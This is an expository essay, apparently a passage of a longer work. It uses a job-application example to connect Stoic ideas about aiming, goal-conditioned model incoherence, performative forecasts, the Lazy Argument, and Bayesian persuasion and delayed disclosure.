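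The Stoics replied that some skills produce nothing beyond their own performance. Cicero's speaker compares wisdom to acting and dancing, whose end is the performance itself, and contrasts it with navigation and medicine. Klein adds that the Stoics also compared virtue to games. It matters little whether a small ball is in a shallow hole, but getting it there from 220 yards in a single stroke may be worth a great deal. A golfer has to aim at the hole for there to be a game, but the value lies in how she plays. Epictetus, a later Stoic, described Socrates at his trial as playing ball with exile and death, handling the ball carefully without treating it as good or bad in itself.

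Games show that an agent can consistently aim at a result while placing all the value in the attempt. Whether this is the right attitude depends on the activity. The job applicant wants the job itself and would gladly get it with a worse letter. A patient would be unhappy to learn that the surgeon cared only about operating well. Yet on Klein's reading of the Stoics, a fully rational doctor does everything in her power to cure the patient but does not desire the cure, because desiring it would mean holding a false belief about what is good.

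Aristotle's distinction between the *function* and the *end* of an uncertain skill, which Klein explains, keeps the useful part of the archer example without this consequence. The end of medicine is health. Its function is to promote health as far as possible, so a doctor whose patient dies may still have done her job completely. She deliberates only about the means she has, but she is right to want the patient to recover even though she can't guarantee it. A controller built this way would aim at success and choose among its actions by the chance of success given each one. It could receive any forecast and be able to choose its next action, and because it still aimed at the outcome, it would have a reason to look for better actions than the ones it already knew. This answers most of Yudkowsky's complaint.

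Aiming at the best action leaves open when to stop, because "doing all one can to hit the mark" describes how to shoot once one has good reason to shoot. Aristotle remarks that even patients who can't recover may be properly treated, and that may mean making them comfortable instead of attempting an operation with a 1% chance of a cure. A doctor who ranked treatments only by the chance of a cure would operate. The Stoics don't recommend choosing that way either. Cicero's speaker insists that health and wealth, though not strictly good, are worth choosing over their opposites, because otherwise wisdom would have nothing to choose between. A wise Stoic could therefore decide that a job is not worth more of her evenings, and she could be acting well in deciding so.

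The archer can also shoot repeatedly, whereas someone who applies for one job gets a single result and can learn little from it about whether she did everything she could. One of Sellars's readers comments that a good archer may miss once while a bad one gets lucky, but that over ten further shots the good archer might hit eight and the bad one none. An archer who believes he is doing all he can, and keeps missing in calm weather, has evidence that he is wrong. That evidence makes it harder for him to slip into the comfortable kind of trying that Yudkowsky describes.

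Sellars also tells of Eugen Herrigel, a German philosopher whose Japanese archery master told him he would shoot better if he stopped caring where the arrow went. But that is advice about motivation, and the goal an agent should have may differ from the one that helps it relax.

### Acting as one would if success were given

A third rule starts from success and works backwards. The controller supposes that it has succeeded, asks what it probably did, and does that. By Bayes' theorem,

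*P*(*a* | *S*) = *P*(*S* | *a*) *P*(*a*) / *P*(*S*).

Here *P*(*a*) is the *prior*, the probability that the controller takes action *a* before it assumes anything about success. *P*(*S*), the overall chance of success, is the same for every action, so the probability of each action given success is proportional to *P*(*S* | *a*) times *P*(*a*).

Suppose the controller in the two-route example is equally likely beforehand to take route A, take route B or stop, and the report shows that it is in the unfavourable world. The weights are then 10 for route A, 18 for route B and 0 for stopping, so the controller takes route A 36% of the time and route B 64%. It never stops, because stopping never succeeds. If both routes' chances of success were a hundred times smaller, the proportions would be the same. Dividing by *P*(*S*) cancels the overall drop in the chance of success and leaves only the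 comparison between actions, so this controller, like a best-action controller, won't stop just because success has become less likely.

The controller chooses less well than the best-action rule. With the report, it succeeds 37.6% of the time rather than 39%, because in the unfavourable world it still takes the worse route more than a third of the time. Without the report, it succeeds only 29.7% of the time, so the overseer has good reason to disclose the report.

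Habit also affects which action the controller takes. If it were nine times as likely beforehand to take route A as route B, it would still take route A 83% of the time in the unfavourable world after supposing success. An applicant who has always written about sales would mostly keep doing so, since most of the successes she can imagine begin with her usual letter.

Supposing success also distorts beliefs about things the controller doesn't control. Without the report, the chance of a favourable world is 50%. It rises to 68% given success, if the three actions were equally likely beforehand, because success is more common in favourable worlds. To pick a letter, the applicant may suppose that she got the job, but she shouldn't conclude from this that the manager probably wants a salesperson.

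AI researchers study this rule because a model that has learned to predict what agents do can also be used to act. They ask it to predict the next move of an agent that will reach the goal, carry out that move, and ask again from the new position. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) show in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models* that this method can fail even when the model's predictions are perfect.

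Their example is a mountain race. A runner first chooses between a ridge path and a forest path, and each path then forks. On the ridge, one branch leads quickly to the finish and the runner always wins, while the other ends in a chasm and the runner always loses. In the forest, both branches lead to the finish more slowly, and the runner wins three times in four on either one. The prior is uniform, so the model assigns equal probability to each direction at every fork.

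Under this prior, the chance of winning by the ridge is the average of 1 and 0, or 1/2, and the chance by the forest is 3/4. The rule weights the two paths in proportion to these chances, so the runner takes the ridge 40% of the time and the forest 60%. If she takes the ridge, she applies the rule again at the next fork, where the branch to the finish has weight 1 and the branch to the chasm has weight 0, so she always goes the right way. The ridge is therefore a certain win for a runner who follows the rule, but she makes her first choice as if it gave her only a 1/2 chance.

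Karwowski and Douglas call this fault *incoherence*. The rule finds the move that would work best if the runner made her later moves at random, but it should find the one that works best if she keeps following the rule. Better predictions don't help, because the model already predicts the random runner correctly.

The error is in the conditional chances of winning, so a best-action controller can make it too. If it also assumed that its later moves would be random, it would put the chance of winning at 1/2 on the ridge and 3/4 in the forest, always take the forest, and win 75% of the time. The runner who conditions on success wins 85% of the time, because she sometimes takes the ridge by chance and then plays it correctly. A best-action controller that knew how it would play the second fork would take the ridge and always win.

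The repair that Karwowski and Douglas analyse is to retrain the model on its own actions. The runner's new habits replace the random prior, and she supposes success again. Since she now always wins by the ridge, each further round multiplies the odds of the ridge against the forest by 4/3. Working this through gives the following figures:

| Times the rule has been applied | Takes the ridge | Chance of winning |
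|---|---|---|
| 0 (random moves) | 50% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 85% |
| 2 | 47% | 86.8% |
| 3 | 54% | 88.6% |
| 11 | 92% | 98.1% |

The first round makes the runner less likely to take the better path, but it still raises her chance of winning because it also teaches her what to do at the second fork. She can't learn that the ridge is safe for her until she has learned this. Karwowski and Douglas prove that the average return never falls from one round to the next, and that the process ends at the best possible policy if the original prior gave every action some chance. An action with a prior of zero keeps a probability of zero however well it would have worked, much as the applicant can't choose a route she has never thought of. They tested the theory only on toy games, but they cite experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues, who found that a common family of learning methods tends to succeed in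 environments where the best move before random play is also the best move before perfect play, and tends to fail elsewhere.

The applicant faces the runner's difficulty when she decides whether to start a letter, because her chance of success depends on how she will finish it. She may put the chance at 15% and stop if she pictures the letter she would write on an average tired evening, or put it at 25% and begin if she pictures the one she would write after deciding to do it properly.

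## Can a forecast of failure cause the failure?

To estimate her own chances, the applicant has to guess how well she will write the letter. Anyone else who forecasts whether she will get the job must also guess whether she will write the letter at all, and the forecast may affect whether she does. "You won't get the job" can therefore mean three different things.

A forecast of failure may mean that she has *poor odds*, with a low chance of success whatever she does. In the unfavourable world of the two-route example, her two letters have chances of 10% and 18%. The forecast may instead mean *futility*, where her chance is the same whatever she does, perhaps because the manager has already signed a contract with someone else. Or it may be a *bare forecast*, a prediction of the outcome that already allows for what she will do. However good her letter would have been, a friend who expects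 her to drop the application can truthfully forecast that she won't get the job.

Only futility makes trying pointless in itself. The value of an attempt depends on how much it raises the chance of success. If the odds are poor, the increase is small, but a large enough prize can still justify the effort. A futile attempt doesn't raise the chance, so the effort is wasted even when success is likely. If the manager has already decided to hire the applicant, the applicant will get the job without the letter and can spend the evening on something else.

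A bare forecast doesn't reveal how much difference an attempt would make. It gives the overall chance of success,

*P*(*S*) = Σₐ *P*(*a*) *P*(*S* | *a*),

where *P*(*a*) is the probability that the controller takes action *a* after hearing the forecast. This sum can be zero because every action is bound to fail, or because the controller is certain to stop. A controller that hears "0%" and concludes that nothing it does could help may be mistaken, and its mistake may be what makes the forecast come true.

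### Two forecasts that both come true

Suppose the controller in the two-route example has never seen the table of chances and knows only that success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20. The overseer knows the table but not which world is actual. It gives the controller a single number, which the controller takes to be its chance of success if it tries. The controller tries route A if the number is at least 20% and stops otherwise.

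If the overseer forecasts "35%", the controller tries and succeeds 35% of the time. If it forecasts "0%", the controller stops and never succeeds. Both forecasts are accurate, so checking the overseer's record would reveal no error in either case. Any other forecast would be inaccurate. For example, "25%" leads to attempts that succeed 35% of the time, and "10%" leads to no attempts. Accuracy therefore doesn't determine whether the overseer should say "35%" or "0%", even though controllers get an average payoff of 15 after the first forecast and 0 after the second.

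If the overseer also knows which world is actual, its options change:

| World | Chance if the controller tries | Forecasts that come true |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 35% | 35% and 0% |
| Favourable | 60% | 60% and 0% |
| Unfavourable | 10% by route A, 18% by route B | 0% only |

In the unfavourable world, no encouraging forecast is accurate. If the overseer reports that the better route has an 18% chance of success, the controller stops and the actual chance becomes zero. A best-action controller wouldn't cause this problem, because a forecast can't change whether it tries.

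An overseer can settle on the discouraging forecast by accident. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) describes a procedure in which a forecaster repeatedly updates its prediction to match the results of the previous one. The procedure leads to an honest forecast, but which one can depend on the starting prediction. In the example, an overseer that starts with "25%" sees 35% of controllers succeed, changes its forecast to "35%" and stays there. An overseer that starts with "15%" sees nobody succeed and changes its forecast to "0%". It then never learns that route A works a third of the time, because nobody tries it.

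Rewarding the overseer for accuracy can make the problem worse. The usual method is a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best average score by reporting the probability she believes. One such rule sets the penalty at the square of the gap between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. An overseer that says "0%" here is never penalized, because the controller stops trying and fails. One that says "35%" gets an average penalty of about 0.23, because each attempt either succeeds or fails. An overseer that optimizes only its score will therefore discourage the controller.

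The same pressure can make a forecast slightly inaccurate. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) includes a model in which a forecast pulls the true chance part of the way toward itself. Suppose an applicant who will certainly send her letter has a 40% chance of success, which moves a fifth of the way toward whatever number she hears. The only accurate forecast is 40%, but under the squared penalty a forecaster scores best by saying about 37%, which lowers the true chance to just over 39%. As a commenter on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains, a forecaster gains points both by being accurate and by making the outcome easier to predict.

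The overseer can remove the ambiguity by giving the chance of success for each action. It can tell the ignorant controller that it has a 35% chance if it takes route A, 9% if it takes route B and none if it stops. These figures are true whatever the controller does, so the overseer doesn't have to predict its response. The controller compares them with its costs and takes route A. In the unfavourable world, where the figures are 10%, 18% and 0%, it would still stop, but it would know that it was stopping because the odds were too poor to justify its costs.

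This works only if the controller's beliefs don't affect how well it carries out each action. Suppose an applicant's letter succeeds 35% of the time when she thinks its chance is at least 30%, and 22% of the time when she is less confident and writes stiffly. The overseer could tell her that she has a 35% chance if she sends it, or a 22% chance, and either forecast would be accurate if she believed it. She would send the letter in either case, but the overseer would again be choosing between two accurate forecasts.

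### Public predictions

Economists took up a general version of this problem after the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about self-fulfilling prophecies in 1948. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* and a paper by Herbert Simon on election polls asked whether a forecaster can publish a prediction that stays correct after people react to it. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains their answer. Let *R*(*f*) be the result when the forecaster announces *f*. The forecast is accurate if *R*(*f*) = *f*, in which case *f* is called a *fixed point* of *R*. If *f* and *R*(*f*) both lie between 0 and 1 and *R* is continuous (has no jumps), at least one fixed point must exist.

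Simon showed this with a drawing that has the forecast on the horizontal axis, the result on the vertical axis, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The curve for *R* can't start below the diagonal at the left edge, because no result is less than 0, or end above it at the right edge, because no result is more than 1. A curve drawn from one edge to the other without lifting the pen therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere.

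The controller in the example doesn't satisfy the condition, since its result jumps from 0% to 35% when the forecast reaches 20%, but it still has two accurate forecasts, 0% and 35%. A complacent applicant may have no accurate forecast. If she sends the letter only when she hears a number below 30%, she has a 35% chance of success after any such number and is certain to fail after hearing 30% or higher. In a letter to a newspaper, *In short* (Barrow, 1998), the astronomer John Barrow made the general objection that the theorem behind Simon's argument can't apply to discrete things like choices.

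A crowd can respond to a forecast more smoothly than any of its members. If a thousand discouraged applicants have stopping thresholds spread evenly between 10% and 30%, the number who try increases gradually as the forecast rises through that range. If each applicant who tries has a 35% chance of success, three forecasts of the overall success rate are accurate. At 0%, nobody tries. At about 23%, two-thirds try and roughly 233 succeed. At 35%, they all try and 350 succeed. Continuity therefore guarantees at least one accurate forecast, but there can be several.

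*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) drops the assumption of smoothness and concludes that accurate prediction is always possible, however forecasts influence outcomes. This is consistent with the complacent applicant's case, because a forecaster can be accurate across many people without being accurate about each one. If the forecaster tells six in seven complacent applicants "just under 30%" and the seventh "30%", the six send their letters and the seventh doesn't, so 30% of the whole group succeed. The paper also argues that older debates about social prediction fell short, and it raises the question of what the broader goals of social prediction should be. The two-route example is one reason to ask, since a forecaster whose only goal is accuracy has no reason to prefer 350 successes to none.

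Even when an accurate forecast exists, a forecaster may be unable to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, notes that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how much they will believe the prediction. Suppose the controller privately expects to fail and averages its own estimate of 0% with the overseer's forecast. If the overseer says "35%", the controller believes 17.5% and stops. The only accurate forecast is then "0%", and the overseer would have to exaggerate, saying at least "40%", to get the controller to make an attempt that has a 35% chance of success. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data.

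Palacio-Vera also distinguishes *hermits*, who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, from *trackers*, who do the same. Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. If everyone is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public prediction can be correct even when no correct private prediction is possible. The main obstacle is then the forecaster's credibility. Similarly, a friend who knows nothing about the firm can tell the discouraged applicant that she has no chance, be believed, and turn out to be right.

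When each of two forecasts would come true if believed, evidence can't settle which one to believe. Antill (2016), in *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief*, argues that a person should then believe whichever would be best if true. Suppose the applicant knows that she will send the letter if she believes she will, and won't if she doesn't. She will be correct either way, so she can decide what to believe by considering whether sending it would be good. Antill distinguishes this from adopting a belief because it is pleasant or useful to have. In his view, she is deciding what will be true, and her reasons for the decision can also be good reasons for the belief.

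This would favour "35%" over "0%" when the world is unknown, because an attempt is worth 15 to the controller. But Antill's argument covers only beliefs that are enough to make themselves true. The applicant's belief that she will get the job isn't enough, because it can get the letter sent but can't make the manager hire her. The argument also doesn't help in the unfavourable world, where no encouraging forecast would come true.

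### The Lazy Argument

Ancient philosophers debated whether knowing the outcome in advance would make effort pointless. Cicero gives the standard argument in *De Fato* ("On Fate"; Latin and English text on the Logic Museum website). If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, whether or not you call one. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the Lazy Argument, or the idle argument, because anyone who accepted it would do nothing. Cicero observes that the argument doesn't depend on fate, because it can start instead from the claim that "you will recover" has been true from all eternity.

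The Stoic Chrysippus replied by distinguishing simple facts from complex ones. If Socrates is going to die on a certain day whatever he does, that is a simple fact. But if Laius is going to have a son, it doesn't follow that he will have one whether or not he sleeps with a woman. Likewise, "Milo will wrestle at Olympia" doesn't imply that he will wrestle with or without an opponent. In these complex cases, fate includes both the outcome and what it requires, which Chrysippus called "condestinate", or fated together. A patient's recovery may be fated together with the call to the doctor.

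Chrysippus's reply applies equally to failure. "You won't get the job" may be true because "you won't send the letter" is true. The mistake in the Lazy Argument is to add "whatever you do" to a forecast that doesn't include it. In terms of the formula above, this means inferring from an overall success chance of 0% that every action has a success chance of 0%. That follows only for actions the controller might take. If the controller is certain to stop, *P*(*a*) is zero for both routes, so the forecast puts no limit on how well either would have worked.

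Carneades, the Stoics' opponent, also thought the Lazy Argument careless, and preferred a different attack. He argued that if earlier causes determine everything, nothing is in our power, but something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Chrysippus had an answer to this too. Someone who pushes a roller starts it moving but doesn't give it its capacity to roll, and an impression likewise prompts a person's response without fully determining it. On this view, a forecast may prompt the applicant to stop, but whether she does also depends on her character. Cicero thought Chrysippus ended up supporting necessity against his will. But even if Carneades is right that determinism leaves nothing in our power, the patient still has a reason to call the doctor, because treatment may be one of the causes of recovery.

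### Knowing the result before choosing

A forecaster infers what will happen from the present. But in *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow considers an oracle whose beliefs about the future come from the future events themselves, much as a witness's memories come from past events. He calls what an agent learns this way *foreknowledge*, and asks how she should choose when it concerns the results of her own choice.

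Sometimes a forecast of failure should stop an agent from trying. Suppose a bet costs $50 and pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, and an oracle tells her it will land tails. Before she heard this, the bet was worth $25 on average. Betting has no effect on how the coin lands, so the forecast is news of futility. She now knows that she would lose and should refuse.

In another of Gallow's cases, a pauper about to go into battle has a 10% chance of surviving without armour and a 90% chance with it, but armour would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. He may be tempted to think that he will survive whether or not he buys it. Gallow calls this a *fatalistic illusion*, in which a person who can't change what he should believe about an outcome concludes that he can't change the outcome. To dispel it, Gallow suggests imagining a friend in the same position and looking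 at each choice knowing how it turned out. If the friend bought armour and survived, it very probably saved his life. If he survived without it, buying it would have wasted his savings.

Gallow supposes that the pauper values his life ten times as much as his savings. According to causal decision theory, buying the armour is then better if the pauper thinks he is more than 20% likely to buy it, and worse if he thinks he is less likely than that. Either choice therefore looks right to a pauper who is confident he will make it. Gallow considers this dependence on self-prediction a fault in the theory, but an old one that also arises without foreknowledge.

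The oracle can also make both choices look wrong. In Gallow's example, an agent can flip either a black coin or a white coin. The black coin lands heads two times in three, and she wins $90 on heads and loses $90 on tails. The white coin lands tails two times in three and has no bet attached. The oracle says that whichever coin she flips will land tails. If she flips the black coin, she loses $90 and would have done better with the white. If she flips the white coin, the prophecy was only about that coin, so she has no new information about how the black one would have landed and has passed up a bet worth $30 on average.

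The applicant would face the same difficulty if an oracle told her that she wouldn't get the job and she didn't know which world she was in. If she sends the letter about sales, it fails and she loses 20. If she stays silent, the prophecy comes true because she sent nothing, and she has given up an attempt worth 15 on average. By Gallow's method, sending the letter is worth 15 − 35*c*, where *c* is her probability that she will send it, so it is worth sending only if *c* is below about 43%. An oracle's prediction is a stronger reason to stop than a friend's bare forecast, because if the oracle is reliable, her attempt would almost certainly fail. If the friend said "0%" only because he expected her to give up, the letter still has its usual 35% chance if she sends it.

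In Gallow's simplest case, an agent can take $1 or $100, and an oracle forecasts that she will take the $1. She should still take the $100. If she takes the $1, she may have known in advance that she would, but that didn't make it inevitable. If she had taken the $100, the forecast would have been false, so she wouldn't have known that she would take the $1. She therefore shouldn't treat the forecast as settled while she is deciding.

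Reuben Stern thinks an agent should compare her options while treating what she already knows about the future as fixed. In his example, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs, and an oracle tells someone who enjoys smoking that his lungs will blacken. Stern advises him to smoke, since the damage is already certain. Gallow objects that if smoking is the only likely cause, the smoker's choice kills him. By Stern's rule, the applicant would treat it as fixed that she doesn't get the job, conclude that the letter could only use up her evening, and stop.

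Gallow objects that this rule can permit plainly bad choices. Suppose the agent is choosing between $1 and $100, and the oracle tells her that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If she holds that fixed, taking the $1 looks as good as taking the $100. The same objection applies to giving up because of a bare forecast. The applicant can hold fixed what her friend knows about the manager, since her letter won't change what the manager wants. She shouldn't hold fixed his guess about whether she will send it, because she is still deciding that.

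## When does withholding bad news raise the chance of success?

In the two-route example, hiding the report raises the success rate from 30% to 35%, because a controller without the report tries route A anyway. If the world has only a 10% chance of being favourable, a controller without the report has a 15% chance of success on route A and 16.2% on route B. Both are below the 20% threshold, so it stops and never succeeds. With full disclosure, the controller tries route A in the favourable world and succeeds 6% of the time overall, so disclosure is better than silence even for an overseer that counts only successes.

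The overseer can do better by disclosing part of what it knows than by disclosing all or none of it. Economists study this problem using a sender who controls the information and a receiver who acts on it, each with different interests.

### Persuading someone who knows the rule

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a sender can change the action of a perfectly rational receiver who knows the sender designed her information to influence her. The sender chooses a rule that gives the probability of each message in each state of the world. The receiver sees the rule and the message, updates her beliefs correctly and acts. The sender can't pay her, and can't distort or hide a message once the rule has produced it.

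"Bayesian Persuasion" uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. Without evidence, she always acquits. If the investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full result, but he chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to run. The investigation that wins him the most convictions incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60% of defendants.

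The judge isn't fooled, since she correctly expects half of the people she convicts to be guilty. But she also gains nothing, because she would reach the right verdict just as often, 70% of the time, by acquitting everyone.

The overseer can use the same method when the world has a 10% chance of being favourable. It always says "try" in the favourable world. In the unfavourable world it says "try" four times in nine and "stop" the rest of the time. Out of 1,000 controllers, 100 are in the favourable world and all of them hear "try". The other 900 are in the unfavourable world, and 400 of them hear "try". A controller that hears "try" therefore puts the chance of a favourable world at 100 in 500, or 20%. Route A then has a 20% chance of success, which is just enough for the controller to take it.

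| Overseer's policy | Attempts per thousand | Successes per thousand | Controller's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure | 100 | 60 | 4 |
| Best rule | 500 | 100 | 0 |

The 40 extra successes come from 400 extra attempts by a route that fails 90% of the time. The attempts use up 8,000 and the successes are worth 4,000, so the net loss of 4,000 cancels the whole benefit of knowing about the favourable world. The controller would do just as well if it ignored the overseer and stopped.

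The applicant's friend could follow such a rule without lying. Suppose he asks the manager whether someone with long experience in sales would get an interview. A manager who wants a salesperson always says yes, and one who wants an engineer says yes four times in nine. The friend passes on whatever answer he gets. He has limited what the applicant learns by asking a vague question instead of a sharper one.

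### When silence is best

The best rule depends on how the success rate varies with *q*, the probability the controller assigns to the world being favourable. The success rate is zero while *q* is below 20%, jumps to 20% when *q* reaches 20%, and then rises in a straight line to 60% when *q* reaches 100%.

A message rule turns the controller's initial belief into a range of possible later beliefs. Their average, weighted by how often each occurs, must equal the initial belief. In the example, half of the controllers end up at 20% and half at 0%, which averages 10%. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that correct updating puts no other limit on the overseer. The overseer can therefore reach any success rate on a straight line between two points of the graph. Its best rate is the height, at the initial belief, of the lowest curve that lies nowhere below the graph and never bends upward. Kamenica and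 Gentzkow call this curve the *concave closure*. Here it runs straight from zero to the point where *q* and the success rate are both 20%, and then follows the graph. At *q* = 10% its height is 10%, so no other rule for a single message can do better.

In the original example, where *q* is 50%, the graph already touches the curve, at 35%, so no rule gives a higher success rate than silence, although some do equally well. For instance, the rumour that is right seven times in ten wouldn't stop the applicant from sending the letter about sales. The overseer can pass on bad news without lowering the success rate if the news is too weak to make the controller stop.

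If the controller would try without any news, an overseer that counts only successes can say nothing. Otherwise, the overseer has to reveal enough of the truth to make its advice to try credible, which means telling some controllers to stop. More generally, Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender gains from persuasion if there is news he would want to share and a slight change in the receiver's beliefs wouldn't change what she does.

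If a controller slows down gradually instead of stopping at a threshold, giving it information can lower its average effort. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a policy of uncertain value. The bureaucrat works harder if he expects the policy to be more valuable, but each further rise in his expectations adds less effort. Suppose his effort is the square root of the value he expects, and the value is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Without further information, his effort is about 0.71. If he learns the value, his effort is 0 or 1, which averages 0.5. Good news raises his effort by less than bad news lowers it, so if he and the politician start with the same beliefs, no experiment raises his average effort.

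Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that under the best rule, when the receiver takes the action the sender likes least, she is certain that it is right. In the example, every controller told "stop" is in the unfavourable world. When the receiver does what the sender wants, she is usually close to choosing otherwise. A controller told "try" is exactly at its threshold, so if it were slightly more cautious than the overseer thought, it would stop and the success rate would be zero.

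An overseer unsure of the threshold should leave a margin. If it says "try" only three times in nine in the unfavourable world, controllers that hear "try" have a 22.5% chance of success by route A. The overall success rate is 9% instead of 10%, and the controllers gain 1 on average.

Kamenica and Gentzkow find that a sender may reveal less as his interests come closer to the receiver's. Suppose the judge becomes more like the prosecutor and will convict anyone with at least a 30% chance of being guilty. She now convicts everyone without seeing any evidence, so the prosecutor does best by producing none.

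### Telling the worker later

In all these cases the receiver decides once. In a long task, she can stop at many points, and the overseer can also choose when to speak.

*Moving the Goalposts* (Ely and Szydlowski, 2020) models a worker who doesn't know how much effort a task requires and an employer who does. Under the best policy, the employer first tells him enough to make him reasonably optimistic that the task is easy. If it is hard, she tells him only after he has worked long enough to be close to finishing. He then completes a task he would not have started if he had known how long it was.

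An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose the firm sends the applicant a test assignment. Finishing it is worth 50 to her, and each evening of work reduces that value by 10. One in four assignments takes three evenings, which leaves her a gain of 20, and the rest take six, which leaves her a loss of 10. On average she would lose 2.5 by completing whatever she was sent, so without information about the length she doesn't start.

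Her friend knows which kind she has and wants her to finish it. If he tells her immediately, she completes only the short ones, which are 25% of all assignments. Suppose instead that he says "start" whenever the assignment is short and two times in three when it is long. When she hears "start", she puts the chance of a short assignment at one in three, expects to break even, and begins. If the assignment is long, he tells her after the first evening. The five remaining evenings will cost 50 and finishing is worth 50, so she carries on. If he had told her any earlier, the remaining work would have cost more than the reward.

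Out of a thousand applicants, 750 now finish instead of 250, and their average gain falls from 5 to 0. None of them commits the sunk-cost fallacy, which is continuing because of what one has already put in. The applicant ignores the evening she has lost and compares the reward with the remaining work. The friend waited to tell her the bad news until that comparison favoured finishing.

Delay can also help the controller in the two-route example. Suppose the first quarter of the work, costing 5 of the 20, is useful for either route, such as finding out about the firm and contacting referees. If the friend gives the applicant the report after that, either letter costs her only another 15. In the unfavourable world, route B is then worth 18 − 15 = 3, so she writes the letter about engineering. She would have stopped if she had known the truth at the start.

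| Policy | Success, favourable world 50% likely | Average payoff | Success, favourable world 10% likely | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate disclosure | 30% | 20 | 6% | 4 |
| Silence throughout | 35% | 15 | 0% | 0 |
| Best single message at the start | 35% | 15 | 10% | 0 |
| Disclosure after preparation | 39% | 19 | 22.2% | 2.2 |

Waiting gives the highest success rate that the two routes allow, because every controller makes an attempt and knows which route to take. It also reduces the controller's payoff less than silence does. If the favourable world is only 10% likely, the controller will begin only if it knows from the start that the report is coming. Knowing this raises the value of beginning from −3.8 to 2.2.

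This works only if some of the effort comes before the choice of route and is useful for both routes. If the applicant had to choose a letter before doing anything else, she would already be working on the wrong one when the news came a quarter of the way through, and starting again would take the full 20.

### Delay without progress

A researcher hoping for a breakthrough may be no nearer to it after a year of work than on the first day. *Motivating Effort with Information about Future Rewards* analyses tasks like this, in which completion comes at random. In its example, a principal investigator knows how promising a project is, but a postdoctoral researcher doesn't. The postdoc gets no bonus for results but would gain a reputation from a breakthrough. He can give up at any time but can't return, and both of them see when the project is finished.

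Suppose one project in three is good. Pursuing a good project to the end is worth 10 to the postdoc after his costs, and pursuing a bad one loses him 10, so without information he refuses. If the investigator can speak only at the start, she faces Kamenica and Gentzkow's problem. Her best rule is to recommend every good project and half of the bad ones.

She could instead promise to reveal the truth at a fixed time *T*, and have him work until then. Let λ be the yearly rate at which projects finish, the same for good and bad ones, and let *r* be the rate at which the postdoc discounts the future. If he works on a bad project until *T* and then abandons it if it is unfinished, he bears a fraction

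1 − e^(−(*r* + λ)*T*)

of the full loss of 10. Two projects in three are bad, so he will accept the arrangement only if this fraction is at most one half. If projects take two years on average (λ = 0.5) and he discounts at 10% a year, the investigator can delay for about 14 months.

The same expression gives the value of this to the investigator, with her discount rate in place of his. If she also discounts at 10%, the bad projects bring her half of what they would if he pursued them all to the end, the same as under the rule for speaking once. If she discounts at 50%, perhaps because she faces a promotion review, they bring her 69% and she prefers to wait. If she doesn't discount and only counts completed projects, they bring her 44% and she should speak at the start.

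This agrees with the model's general result that, when good and bad tasks finish at the same rate, delay helps the principal only if she is less patient than the agent. Delay gets everyone to work early on but leads more people to give up later, so it doesn't help an overseer that only cares whether the task is eventually done.

The result changes if good projects tend to finish sooner, because each month without a breakthrough is then evidence that the project is bad. If good projects finish at a rate of 1 a year and bad ones at 0.5, a year without success cuts the odds that a project is good by about 39%. Delaying disclosure helps in this case however patient the principal is, because it can offset the discouragement this causes. A patient principal uses the policy described earlier, in which bad news arrives at a random time and the agent stays equally hopeful until it does. An impatient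 principal still does best to wait as long as the agent will tolerate and then reveal everything.

When quality has more than two levels and completion rates are equal, an impatient principal tells the agent at each moment whether quality is above or below a cutoff. Adding wages doesn't change what she reveals, provided the wages can't depend on effort or completion.

### Recent extensions

In some newer models, the principal hides good news. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2025), in *Feedback Design in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, consider a worker whose performance must meet a threshold. The best policy starts with a silent phase, in which he works without feedback, followed by a transparent phase, in which he stops as soon as he meets the threshold. Silence produces more effort because the worker can't tell when he has done enough. But a worker without feedback is more expensive to motivate, and hiding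 information becomes more costly over time, so the silent phase comes first. In their slides on the model, *Feedback in Dynamic Moral Hazard*, success in the silent phase earns a larger reward than success in the transparent one. This policy suits a principal who values effort for its own sake. Work done after the threshold is met doesn't raise the chance of meeting it, so the result doesn't support hiding news from someone who only needs to succeed once.

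Bad news can also increase effort. In *Diagnostic Feedback under Hidden Task Difficulty* (2025), an evaluator who knows how hard a task is decides whether to pay for a test of the agent's ability. Favourable feedback motivates the agent on a hard task, but unfavourable feedback can motivate him on an easy one, presumably because only a less able person has to work to pass it. The agent also learns something about the task from the evaluator's decision to test him. The evaluator pays for the test because of this inference, and when the difficulty is public, no evaluator buys it, whether the task is hard or easy. Hiding the difficulty can therefore produce more information about the agent. Whether it also makes people better off overall depends on the value and burden of the extra effort and on the price of the test.

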